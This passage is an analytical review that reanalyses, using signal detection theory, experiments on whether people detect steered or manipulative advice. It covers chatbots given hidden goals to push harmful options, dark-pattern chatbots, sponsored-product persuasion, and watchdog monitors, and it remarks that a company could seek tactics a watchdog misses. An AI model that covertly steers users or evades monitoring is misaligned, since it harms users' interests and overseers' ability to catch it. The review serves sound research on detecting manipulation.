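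The label did not clearly change what people chose either. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label than in the unlabelled persuasion group, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a useful protective effect is still possible. The comparison also spans two rounds of recruitment, since the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed groups in February.

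At the end, shoppers could keep the book or take one dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the unlabelled persuasion group, the share who kept the book fell by 5.2 points, from 37.6% to 32.4%. In the labelled group it fell by 5.0 points, although they had seen the labels all along. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels had not made the persuasion clear to these shoppers. But the share also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, where the chatbot had not argued for any book, so people may partly have been reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation.

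This disclosure removed all doubt about which books were sponsored, but it changed few decisions. Most shoppers who had kept their book kept it again. A higher d' would therefore not guarantee different choices, at least when the stakes are a dollar and a book the person may like anyway.

### Suspicions that nobody asked about

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included an adviser without a hidden goal, but never directly asked participants whether they had noticed a hidden goal. Each of 233 people talked through three imaginary decisions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some faced financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

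A neutral chatbot had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative chatbot had the hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. After the three conversations, participants wrote their overall impressions, and the researchers counted how many participants mentioned something like an ulterior motive. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

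| Decisions | Chatbot | People | Mentioned a hidden motive | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 40 | 0 | 28.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 38 | 5 (13%) | 61.4% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with strategies | 38 | 11 (29%) | 59.6% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 39 | 1 (3%) | 12.8% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 37 | 3 (8%) | 42.3% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with strategies | 41 | 4 (10%) | 41.5% |

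(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the shifts in the first two rows.)

Across the two manipulative chatbots, 16 of 76 people mentioned a hidden motive after financial decisions and 7 of 78 did after emotional ones. With the log-linear correction for extreme rates, d' is about 1.46 for financial decisions and 0.47 for emotional ones. The value for financial decisions is higher than any value for the judges or shoppers, although only 21% of people mentioned a hidden motive. The value for emotional decisions is about the same as for shoppers facing open persuasion without a label.

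The d' estimate for financial decisions is imprecise, however, because nobody in the neutral group mentioned a motive. If one of those 40 people had, d' would be 1.00 instead of 1.46. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 7%, which would make d' about 0.7, about one in 18 such experiments would produce no mentions among 40 people. The difference between the groups is large enough that people probably did have some sensitivity to manipulation in financial decisions, but how much is unknown.

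For emotional decisions, the differences between the three groups were not significant. Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation was more covert in these decisions. This is plausible, because a buyer can compare a recommendation with a budget and a list of features, while someone with a troubled friendship has less to check the advice against. But people may be more willing to accuse a shopping assistant than a counsellor of having a motive, which would be a difference in threshold. With one mention among 79 people across the two neutral groups, the false-alarm rates are too low to distinguish these explanations.

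The two manipulative chatbots moved people towards harmful options about equally often, but in financial decisions the one with a list of strategies drew 11 mentions and the other drew 5. That difference was not significant. If it is real, obvious tactics made the steering easier to notice but no more effective, so a company that wanted to steer its users would have no reason to use them.

Sabour and colleagues also cite the large majority in every group who called their chatbot helpful, including 79% to 87% in the financial groups with a manipulative chatbot, as evidence that people were mostly unaware of the manipulation. But people can find a chatbot helpful and still suspect it of having an agenda. The researchers coded the written answers themselves and don't report being blind to which chatbot each person had used. A coder who knows that a chatbot was manipulative may more readily interpret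 a vague complaint as suspicion.

### How the question changes the threshold

When steering was present, 55% of judges reported it when rating how noticeable bias had been, 22% of shoppers reported it in answer to a yes-or-no question, and 15% of participants mentioned it when they had to raise the matter themselves (this last figure combines financial and emotional decisions). The false-alarm rates, in the same order, were 49%, 11% and about 1%. The detection rates can't be used to rank the forms of steering, because the researchers asked in such different ways.

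Someone with a d' of 1 throughout would detect 83% of the steering at the first of these false-alarm rates, 40% at the second and 11% at the third. The tasks also differed, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole spread. But signal detection theory would predict this order from the demands of each question.

People volunteer a suspicion only if they think of steering without help, feel fairly sure of it, and consider it worth writing down. Many people who suspect something will leave it out. Unprompted remarks therefore give few false alarms, but they greatly understate how many people had some evidence of steering.

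If participants are asked directly afterwards whether they noticed any steering, they don't have to think of the possibility themselves. But the question also suggests that there was something to notice, which may lead them to reinterpret innocent remarks. A scale with one point for "Not at all" and six for degrees of noticeability makes it even easier to report a little bias. Participants also have to rely on memory, and they have already made their choice, so a shopper who has just picked the promoted book may not want to say that a chatbot talked them into it.

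Asking people to flag suspicious messages during the conversation would reduce reliance on memory and give many judgements per person. But it would also keep reminding them of manipulation, as would a program that raised live alerts about steering. Small false-alarm rates also add up over a conversation. A user who flags 5% of innocent messages will flag at least one in 40% of innocent ten-message conversations, if the judgements are independent. With a d' of 1 for each message, the same user would flag at least one message in 95% of conversations where the adviser steers throughout, but in only 64% of those where it steers in just two messages. Counting flagged messages would therefore give quite different detection rates from counting flagged conversations, even with the same data.

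Researchers could use these differences by asking the same people several questions, starting with the least suggestive. Participants would first describe their impressions freely, then say whether they had noticed any steering, then rate how strongly they suspected it, and finally name the option they thought the adviser favoured, even if they had noticed nothing. If an unsteered group answered the same questions, each question before the last would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at a different threshold. Later answers would be less spontaneous, because the earlier questions would have suggested to people that the advice might be steered.

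## Trials of warnings, instructions, feedback and training

The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment marked particular books. People learn from most warnings only that an adviser can be wrong or biased, and they must work out which pieces of advice to doubt. They must also do this when they get a briefing before a chat, feedback on past decisions, or training in how manipulation works.

Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect little from warnings, instructions, feedback and training. Someone who learns that faults are common should lower their threshold for reporting one, which raises both hits and false alarms. Sensitivity rises only if the person also gets better evidence from each piece of advice, by looking harder or knowing what to look for, or holds the threshold steadier from case to case.

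### Telling people to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a sceptical instruction on 131 people. In a first session, participants sorted 216 images without help. Some sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated fakes, and others sorted coloured shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In a second session, they sorted the same material with advice that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. Its accuracy was about 90% in the first third of the session, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, and then returned to 90%.

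Both groups heard that the AI was very good at the task, made some errors and was worth using. The sceptical group also heard that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The published counts show how often each group rejected wrong and right advice. The d' and c in the table are calculated from these pooled rates, counting each rejection of wrong advice as a hit.

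| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d' | c | Images sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 | 79.4% |
| Sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 | 79.2% |

The sceptical group rejected slightly more of everything. Neither difference is statistically convincing, and sensitivity was practically the same.

More suspicion would not have helped much over the session as a whole. About 20% of the advice was wrong, so with a d' of 1.2 and equal stakes the best threshold, c, was about 1.2, and both groups were already far more suspicious than that. At the best threshold they would have caught only 28% of the wrong advice but sorted about 82% of the images correctly. Copying every answer would have given 79.7%, slightly more than either group achieved. In the middle of the session, when 40% of the advice was wrong, the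 best c fell to about 0.3, and a warning that lowered the threshold then could have been useful.

Peters and Scharlau's own analysis uses the type of image as the signal, so their d' measures how well people sorted images, with or without advice. They estimated it with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's d' and c as draws from a bell curve for the group and estimates the individual and group values together. The model gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number. It is useful here because only about 43 of each person's 216 pieces of advice were wrong, and estimates from so few cases are uncertain. It pulls these estimates towards the group average and carries their uncertainty into the comparison.

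For each person, the researchers subtracted d' without advice from d' with advice, separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose someone shifts their threshold s units in favour of the advice. If the advice is right, z(H) rises by s and z(F) falls by s, so d' rises by 2s. If the advice is wrong, d' falls by 2s. Over-reliance appears as a fall in d' with wrong advice, and under-reliance as too small a rise with right advice. If a person could tell which advice was wrong, their d' would rise with right advice and not fall with wrong advice.

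Participants showed both. In the neutral group, d' rose by about 1.5 with right advice and fell by 0.68 with wrong advice. The rise may be larger because people had also become better at sorting, perhaps through practice. In the sceptical group, the rise was 0.13 smaller, and the 95% interval for this difference excludes zero. The fall was 0.64, which is 0.04 smaller, but the interval for that difference includes zero. A small reduction in s alone would shrink both the rise and the fall in this way. The instruction therefore increased under-reliance and reduced over-reliance slightly at most.

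Across all images, advice raised d' by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group, with overlapping intervals. In their discussion, Peters and Scharlau describe no change in performance, with a small tendency to worsen. This fits the numbers better than their abstract, where they write that the instruction worsened performance. They ran each task in a laboratory and online, and the instruction seemed to help in only one of the four versions.

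It is unclear whether people noticed that the advice had become worse. Participants rated their trust five times. Peters and Scharlau write in their discussion that trust fell during the bad phase, but in their abstract that it rose. The signs in their regression table seem to fit the abstract. Sorting performance returned to its earlier level once the advice improved.

Many chatbots display a similar warning that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before the conversation did not change users' attitudes to the output, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Keeping the disclaimer visible may matter, but a fall in over-reliance alone doesn't show that users became better at telling good advice from bad.

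### Telling people to ignore an aid

A blunter instruction had a larger effect in earlier work on a simpler aid. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. Participants searched mammograms for masses the researchers had inserted, while a red box sometimes marked a suspicious area. The box marked the mass correctly on 60% of the images that had one, marked the wrong place on another 20%, and appeared on a quarter of the images without a mass.

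In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that a wrong box was likely to make them miss a cancer. This mild warning had no detectable effect on misses, false alarms, d' or c.

In the second experiment, one group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The other group read that the boxes were often incorrect, and then "Please IGNORE the CAD [computer-aided detection] cues and DO NOT use them". When a box was wrong, the group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Kunar and Watson plot d' and c and report the differences between groups as effect sizes, measured in standard deviations between people.

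| Difference between the "ignore" and "use" groups | Cancer in half the images | Cancer in a tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| d', wrong box | 1.15 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Misses, wrong box | 0.69 fewer | No significant difference |
| False alarms, wrong box | 0.72 fewer | 0.96 fewer |
| c | Stricter for correct boxes only (0.71) | Stricter overall |

These are effect sizes, so 1.15 doesn't mean that d' was 1.15 higher. The third experiment, in the right-hand column, repeated the second with rarer cancers.

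The signal here is the cancer, so a higher d' shows that people were better at detecting cancers despite the wrong boxes, but not that they could recognise which boxes were wrong. Kunar and Watson suggest that a red box captures attention and makes people less likely to search the rest of the image. Someone who expects the box to be wrong may search more widely, which would be a real gain in sensitivity because they take in more of the evidence. Any wider search apparently took no extra time, since the "ignore" group in the second experiment averaged 1.6 seconds per image and the "use" group 1.7.

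The "ignore" group did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers in either experiment, even though ignoring the boxes might be expected to remove the benefit of the correct ones. Wrong boxes still led to more errors even after the strong warning, so people may have been unable to ignore the boxes completely.

The experiments had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen partly because the other group followed the instruction to use the boxes. The instruction to ignore them was also better advice when cancers were rare. By the trial counts, 60 of the 105 boxes in the second experiment marked a cancer, compared with 60 of the 305 in the third. With 20 people per group, the evidence on errors is weak. Kunar and Watson describe the Bayesian evidence for fewer misses and fewer false alarms in the second experiment as anecdotal, though the evidence for a higher d' was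 very strong.

Telling people to ignore an aid is also of limited use against steered advice, because an organisation that knew the advice was steered could withdraw the aid, and one that did not know would have no reason to give the instruction.

### Feedback after each decision

Feedback had a different effect in the earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, where students worked with a better or a weaker aid, both simpler than a chatbot. All the students had first practised with their aid for 80 trials with feedback, so the experiment compared continuing the feedback with stopping it.

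With the better aid, the joint d' of student and aid was 2.5 with feedback and 2.0 without. For someone with no response bias, these values correspond to 89% and 84% correct. With the weaker aid, feedback did not change the joint d'.

Students shifted their thresholds more with feedback, which made them less likely to catch the better aid's mistakes. We can use those shifts and the students' own d' to calculate how often they should have rejected its advice, assuming that the aid's errors were independent of theirs.

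| Better aid | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 40% | 2% |
| Without feedback | 58% | 6% |

Feedback lowered hits and false alarms together. Because the aid was right nine times in ten, the lower false-alarm rate was worth more.

The change in average thresholds explains only part of the improvement, however. By the same calculation, the joint d' should have been about 2.8 with feedback and 2.7 without, a difference of less than 0.2, but the observed difference was 0.5. Students without feedback also varied more, with a standard deviation in d' of 0.7 compared with 0.3 for those with feedback. Some of them may have used the aid badly or inconsistently, which the average shift would hide. Feedback may have raised the measured d' by steadying students' thresholds.

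Feedback did not noticeably change how much students trusted the better aid (3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without), but they were more confident in their decisions with feedback (4.0) than without it (3.2). A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have shown the change in how they used the aid.

The feedback in this experiment was immediate and always correct. A customer who accepts a steered recommendation may never learn that another account would have paid more. If the account performs as promised, the advice will seem to have been good, so the customer could become less likely to question the next recommendation.

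### Training against manipulative news

Training could raise sensitivity by teaching people what to look for. Inoculation, the most studied method, exposes people to weakened examples of manipulative tactics so that they recognise the tactics later. The best-known versions are online games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, and others use short videos. All of the evidence on inoculation concerns news items and social media posts, not automated advice.

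Early studies of inoculation games usually had people rate the reliability of true and fake items before and after playing. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies with ROC curves. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination. Players became more inclined to call any item false. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) applied the same analysis to new data and also found more suspicion, with little if any effect on sensitivity. Both papers add that players may instead have kept their thresholds and come to see all items as less true. A change in c is consistent with either explanation.

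The original studies had reported better discernment because they compared average ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, explain why this comparison can mislead. On a seven-point scale, a person needs six thresholds, one for each step up from a rating of 1. An item's rating is 1 plus the number of thresholds its evidence exceeds. The difference between the average ratings of true and fake items is therefore

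difference = sum over the six thresholds of (share of true items above it − share of fake items above it)

Each term depends on where that threshold lies. If true and fake items are one standard deviation apart (d' = 1), a threshold midway between them contributes 0.38, while one far to either side contributes almost nothing. The same sensitivity can therefore produce any difference from near zero to 2.3 points. Higham and colleagues calculate three examples, all with a d' of 1.

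| How people use the scale | Average rating, true items | Average rating, fake items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds spread evenly around the midpoint | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Strict, with mostly low ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

In the second row, a player who became stricter would seem more discerning. In the third, a player who became more willing to give extreme ratings would seem more than twice as discerning. The area under the ROC curve avoids most of this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings. It varied by 0.019 across the three examples.

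In a study of the game *Bad News*, Higham and colleagues found that average ratings of both fake and true posts fell after play. About 1,200 players rated seven fake posts and two true ones before and after the game. The larger fall for fake posts suggested better discernment, but the area under the curve, which measures discernment, did not change significantly (0.82 before and 0.83 after). Players' reluctance to call a post reliable rose from 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

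The confound also affects meta-analyses. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* and found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information more credible (by 0.20). These opposite movements don't establish better discernment, because a change in thresholds could also produce them. Greater suspicion alone would lower both ratings, but between the first and third rows of the table, the average for true items rises and the average for fake items falls purely because people use more extreme ratings.

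### The later analysis of 33 experiments

Supporters of inoculation have since responded with an analysis that does separate sensitivity from response bias. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used a hierarchical Bayesian model to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without making people more suspicious or more credulous overall.

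This result no longer depends on average ratings, so the objection about them does not apply. It also draws on far more data than the reanalysis of five studies, which might have missed a small improvement. The early critics could still be right about the studies they examined, where people did become more suspicious, because an average over 33 experiments can show no change in response bias even if some of the games produced one.

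Tom Stafford, a psychologist who follows the dispute, points out a different weakness in *Helping people spot misinformation*, which is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the fake items had unusually clear signs of manipulation, people could learn to recognise those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. More experiments with similar items would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this doubt. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. Even so, he thinks inoculation is more likely to work than he did before the new analysis.

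The best way to settle this would be for outside researchers to choose the true and fake items without knowing which tactics the training covers, and then measure both rates. If trained people still did better, the improvement could not come from items that happened to match the lessons.

Training can improve people's detection of some falsehoods but not others. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that directed some participants' attention to accuracy. These participants became slightly better (0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but not those that supported action. Their judgements of true statements hardly changed, so the small gain in hits for the first kind of falsehood came without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

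### Favouring one's own views

Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate three influences on judgements of truth: sensitivity to the difference between true and false information, the overall threshold for judging information true, and myside bias. Myside bias is the tendency to apply a lower threshold to information that agrees with one's views than to information that conflicts with them. Measuring it requires separate hit and false-alarm rates for agreeing and conflicting information.

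Suppose a reader has a d' of 1.5 for all news but requires more evidence before calling a welcome story false.

| Stories | False stories called false (H) | True stories called false (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unwelcome | 89% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both together | 75% | 25% | 1.33 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the reader seems to have no response bias and slightly less sensitivity than they really have. Training that removed the myside bias would raise the pooled d' to 1.5, and a researcher might conclude that the reader had learned to recognise false stories. Training that made people more suspicious of unwelcome stories and less suspicious of welcome ones could leave the pooled c unchanged. So although Simchon and colleagues found no change in overall response bias, people could still have become more or less partisan in their judgements.

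The same separation could matter for automated advice, although Gawronski and colleagues study how people judge information in general. A shopper may accept a recommendation for a brand they already like on weak evidence, but examine a rival brand's claims closely. An automated adviser with data on the shopper's preferences could steer them with recommendations they were already inclined to accept. Averaging the threshold over all recommendations would hide this weakness.

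It is uncertain whether training people to spot fake news would help them against steered advice. A fake headline often contains something to recognise, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. A chatbot that leaves out a cheaper product may use no such tactics. People who have learned to look for manipulative language might even become more confident in steered advice that is calm and accurate. Researchers could test this by giving shoppers either inoculation training or an unrelated game, then randomly assigning each shopper to a steered or an honest chatbot. Purchases made with the honest chatbot would show whether the training also puts people off good recommendations.

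## Trials of explanations, live alerts and withheld recommendations

Other kinds of help are more specific than a general warning. A chart can show how a program treats different groups of people, and an alert can appear beside a suspicious message during a conversation. Designers can also show a recommendation only after people have judged the case themselves, or withhold it altogether.

Hiding a recommendation until people have examined the case stops it from influencing what they look at. An alert should raise people's sensitivity if it appears more often on steered advice than on honest advice, but it could also make them suspicious of all advice.

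### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some words misleadingly suggested a theme. One group worked alone, and four had help based on answers from the language model GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. Three of the four groups with help saw the AI's recommendation, while the fourth could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but not its recommendation. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

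The signal is the theme, so a hit is a correctly reported theme, and a lower c means people report themes more readily. Neither measures whether people caught the AI's mistakes.

| Help | Change in c compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

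The type of help had no significant main effect on d', and accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias by lowering the amount of evidence people require.

The changes are small in practical terms. If half of the ten sets in a phase contained a theme, one extra "yes" would lower a person's c by about 0.2 to 0.35. Without help, people were very reluctant to report a theme, with an estimated c of 1.16, and they still leaned towards "no" after the largest change. If themes were present about half the time and a miss was as serious as a false alarm, the recommendations moved people closer to the best threshold.

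Copying the AI's answers could produce the same result without any change in how people judge evidence. Suppose someone working alone has a d' of 1 and a c of 0.8, which gives 38% hits and 10% false alarms. The AI has 70% hits and 30% false alarms. If this person copies the AI on a random fifth of the sets and judges the rest as before, hits rise to 45% and false alarms to 14%. The measured c falls by 0.19, while d' falls only from 1.00 to 0.96. To distinguish copying from a lower standard of evidence, researchers could start by comparing people's answers when the AI reported a theme with their answers when it reported none.

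It is also unclear whether withholding the recommendation made a difference. Each estimate in the table has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 0.10 difference between evidence alone and a recommendation alone could easily be due to chance. Every group's d' improved between the two phases, but the group without a recommendation improved most. That group also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per set compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

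Benk and Miller report that people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but a similar c, and conclude that experts are as susceptible to the hidden bias as novices. That doesn't follow from a similar overall c. They would need to show that recommendations changed c by the same amount in both groups.

Withholding a recommendation would remove only one way of steering users. A shopping assistant that recommends no product can still choose which products and reviews to display. People who believe they have weighed the evidence independently might have even less reason to suspect the assistant.

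### Marks shown after a first look

Designers can also delay advice instead of withholding it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with red boxes that imitate an older type of detection aid. Kunar and Watson later told people to use or ignore the same kind of boxes. In the 2022 study, twenty students searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and a tenth of the images contained a cancer. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, students gave an answer first and then decided whether to check it against the boxes.

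Students checked the boxes on only 34% of images, and they did not check them significantly more often when there was a cancer. The d' and c in the table are calculated from the average rates.

| Boxes | Cancers reported (H) | False alarms (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 74% | 30% | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| On request | 68% | 17% | 1.42 | 0.24 |

These rates suggest that students were stricter when they had to ask for the boxes. But Kunar analysed each student and each kind of box separately, and found a stricter threshold with automatic boxes and no overall difference in d'. Averaging in a different order can change d' and c, so it is unclear in which condition students were stricter. Many students also answered within a fifth of a second, too fast to search an image, and Kunar excluded 14% of the responses as outliers.

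If the average rates hold for the whole set of images, showing the boxes on request instead of automatically would prevent 117 false alarms per 1,000 images but result in six more missed cancers. Automatic boxes would be better if missing a cancer were more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

In Kunar's other experiment, the boxes always appeared after students had given a first answer. Students missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes, especially when a box was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms, which suggests higher sensitivity. But these students saw every image twice, and the extra look may have helped as much as the delay. Kunar could have tested this by showing another group every image twice with the boxes present from the start.

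Delaying steered advice would let people form their own answer first and then compare it with the advice. This seems most useful when they can judge the case without the adviser, as a doctor can when reading a scan. A shopper who relies on a chatbot to learn which products exist has no initial answer to compare with the advice.

### Charts of a program's skew

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people in the US decided whether to grant parole to offenders. The researchers had adapted the offenders' profiles from court records so that ethnicity and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group its bias harmed, and how much each piece of information contributed.

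The researchers had made up the AI's recommendations, which were right half the time for every group, so the AI was not skewed. They had also generated the charts at random, half with high bias and half with low bias.

Daish and colleagues measured unfairness as how much each person's accuracy differed, in either direction, between ethnic groups and between men and women. The average gap was smallest with charts, and they conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the gap also depends on how many cases each person decides. The last column gives the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the accuracy in all three conditions.

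| Condition | Cases per person | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

When a person decides eight cases, four come from each group, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points, compared with about 6 points when they decide 32. Chance alone would therefore produce a fall in the accuracy gap like the one observed. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant, but these figures suggest that it could explain the whole improvement. Comparing eight randomly chosen cases from each condition would remove the problem.

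The charts also seemed to make refusals of parole more accurate. On average, 45% of refusals were correct when people decided alone, 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% is oddly low, because half of the offenders went on to reoffend, and a group that is right in 60% of such cases must be right in more than half of its refusals. The average may have counted people who refused nobody as having 0% correct refusals. Refusing nobody would happen more often with eight cases than with 32.

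Overall, people agreed with the AI about as often with charts (57%) as without them (59%). The results aren't broken down by whether the charts showed high or low bias. Comparing how often people overruled the AI under each type would show whether they acted on the charts, but not whether charts help people recognise skewed advice, because these charts were unrelated to the recommendations. To test that, researchers would need to show people accurate charts for a skewed program and an even-handed one, then check whether they reject more of the skewed program's bad recommendations without also rejecting more of its sound ones.

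Another kind of explanation describes how an adviser checked its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* tested such accounts with five language models as overseers of restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence of the fault was always visible, and the models rejected 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations however much detail the account gave. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of sound recommendations that the models rejected (the false-alarm rate) rose from 39% to 60%, and for one model from 58% to 96%. The average c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' stayed between 2.3 and 2.7, though with so many hit rates near 100%, these values of d' depend partly on the correction for extreme rates. With the longest account, labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced that one model's false-alarm rate from 96%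 to 65%. The experiment included no human overseers, so it doesn't show whether people would react in the same way.

### A watchdog beside the conversation

A live alert can reach people just before they act on a particular suggestion. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested such alerts on 150 people in the US, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern, a manipulative design that steers people against their interests, in 10 of its 28 turns. For example, it praised one hotel and barely described another, flattered the user, or claimed to remember the smell of bread. After each of these turns, people made a choice that showed whether they followed the chatbot's suggestion.

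A separate language model checked every turn for dark patterns. In two of the five groups, when the model detected one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected type and asked the user to reconsider the message. One group could dismiss these alerts, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups instead read a briefing about dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. Everyone could flag messages they thought contained a dark pattern.

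| Group (30 people each) | Followed steered suggestions | Flagged steered messages |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissible alerts followed significantly fewer suggestions than the group without help. The difference was 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 calculated from the published standard deviations. The effect was especially clear for the hotel, where half of the people without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated option that the chatbot praised, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

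The other three groups also followed fewer suggestions, by 9 to 12 points, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that having to write a reply may have taken attention away from the message. But they didn't measure attention, and the two groups with alerts did not differ significantly. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish which kind of help works best.

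Following a suggestion was not always a mistake. After flattering users, the chatbot made a suggestion that may have been good. Missing answers are another difficulty. At the last turn of each task, 54 choices across all five groups went unanswered, and the researchers counted these as refusals to follow the chatbot. The 18-point difference also corresponds to 54 of the 300 choices in each group. The missing answers could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of them came from the group with dismissible alerts, but a less extreme imbalance would still affect the estimate.

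The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 80% of people flagged none of the ten steered messages. People given the briefings, which resemble a short inoculation, flagged the most, but the differences between groups were not significant. The published rates leave out flags on the chatbot's 18 ordinary turns, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If the briefings also led people to flag more ordinary messages, they might only have lowered people's threshold for flagging.

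### When the alert is wrong

The model that raises the alerts also has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. For the group with dismissible alerts, it detected 87% of the scripted dark patterns and raised an alert on 23% of the other turns, for a d' of about 1.9. About one alert in three came at a turn with no scripted dark pattern. Some of these alerts may have been justified, because the chatbot could use a dark pattern without being instructed to. But when two researchers coded a sample of turns, each found dark patterns in only 2% of the turns without a scripted one.

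In everyday use, dark patterns may be much rarer than in the experiment, where they made up more than a third of the turns. If one turn in a hundred contained a dark pattern, about one in 27 of the same model's alerts would be correct. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Ignoring most alerts would be reasonable if most were false, but users would lose much of the protection the alerts provide.

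False alerts could also make people reject good suggestions. People without help turned down 28% of the steered suggestions, and those with dismissible alerts turned down 46%. Suppose people without help also turn down 20% of honest suggestions. If each alert affects only the suggestion it accompanies, and false alerts are as influential as correct ones, people with alerts would turn down about 25% of honest suggestions. Their d' for telling steered from honest suggestions would rise from 0.27 to 0.59. But if alerts made people more suspicious of all the chatbot's suggestions, people would turn down 36% of honest ones and d' would stay at 0.27.

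Poonsiriwong and colleagues could check this with their own data, because people also made choices at some ordinary turns. They could compare how often people with and without alerts accepted the chatbot's ordinary suggestions, and test whether false alerts lowered acceptance.

Missed dark patterns could also do harm because people who trust the watchdog may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a message is safe, just as a radiologist raises the threshold when an aid gives no alarm. If so, people with the watchdog would follow more of the suggestions it missed than people without it. A company that wanted to steer users could then look for tactics that the watchdog fails to detect.

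### Revealing the adviser's motive

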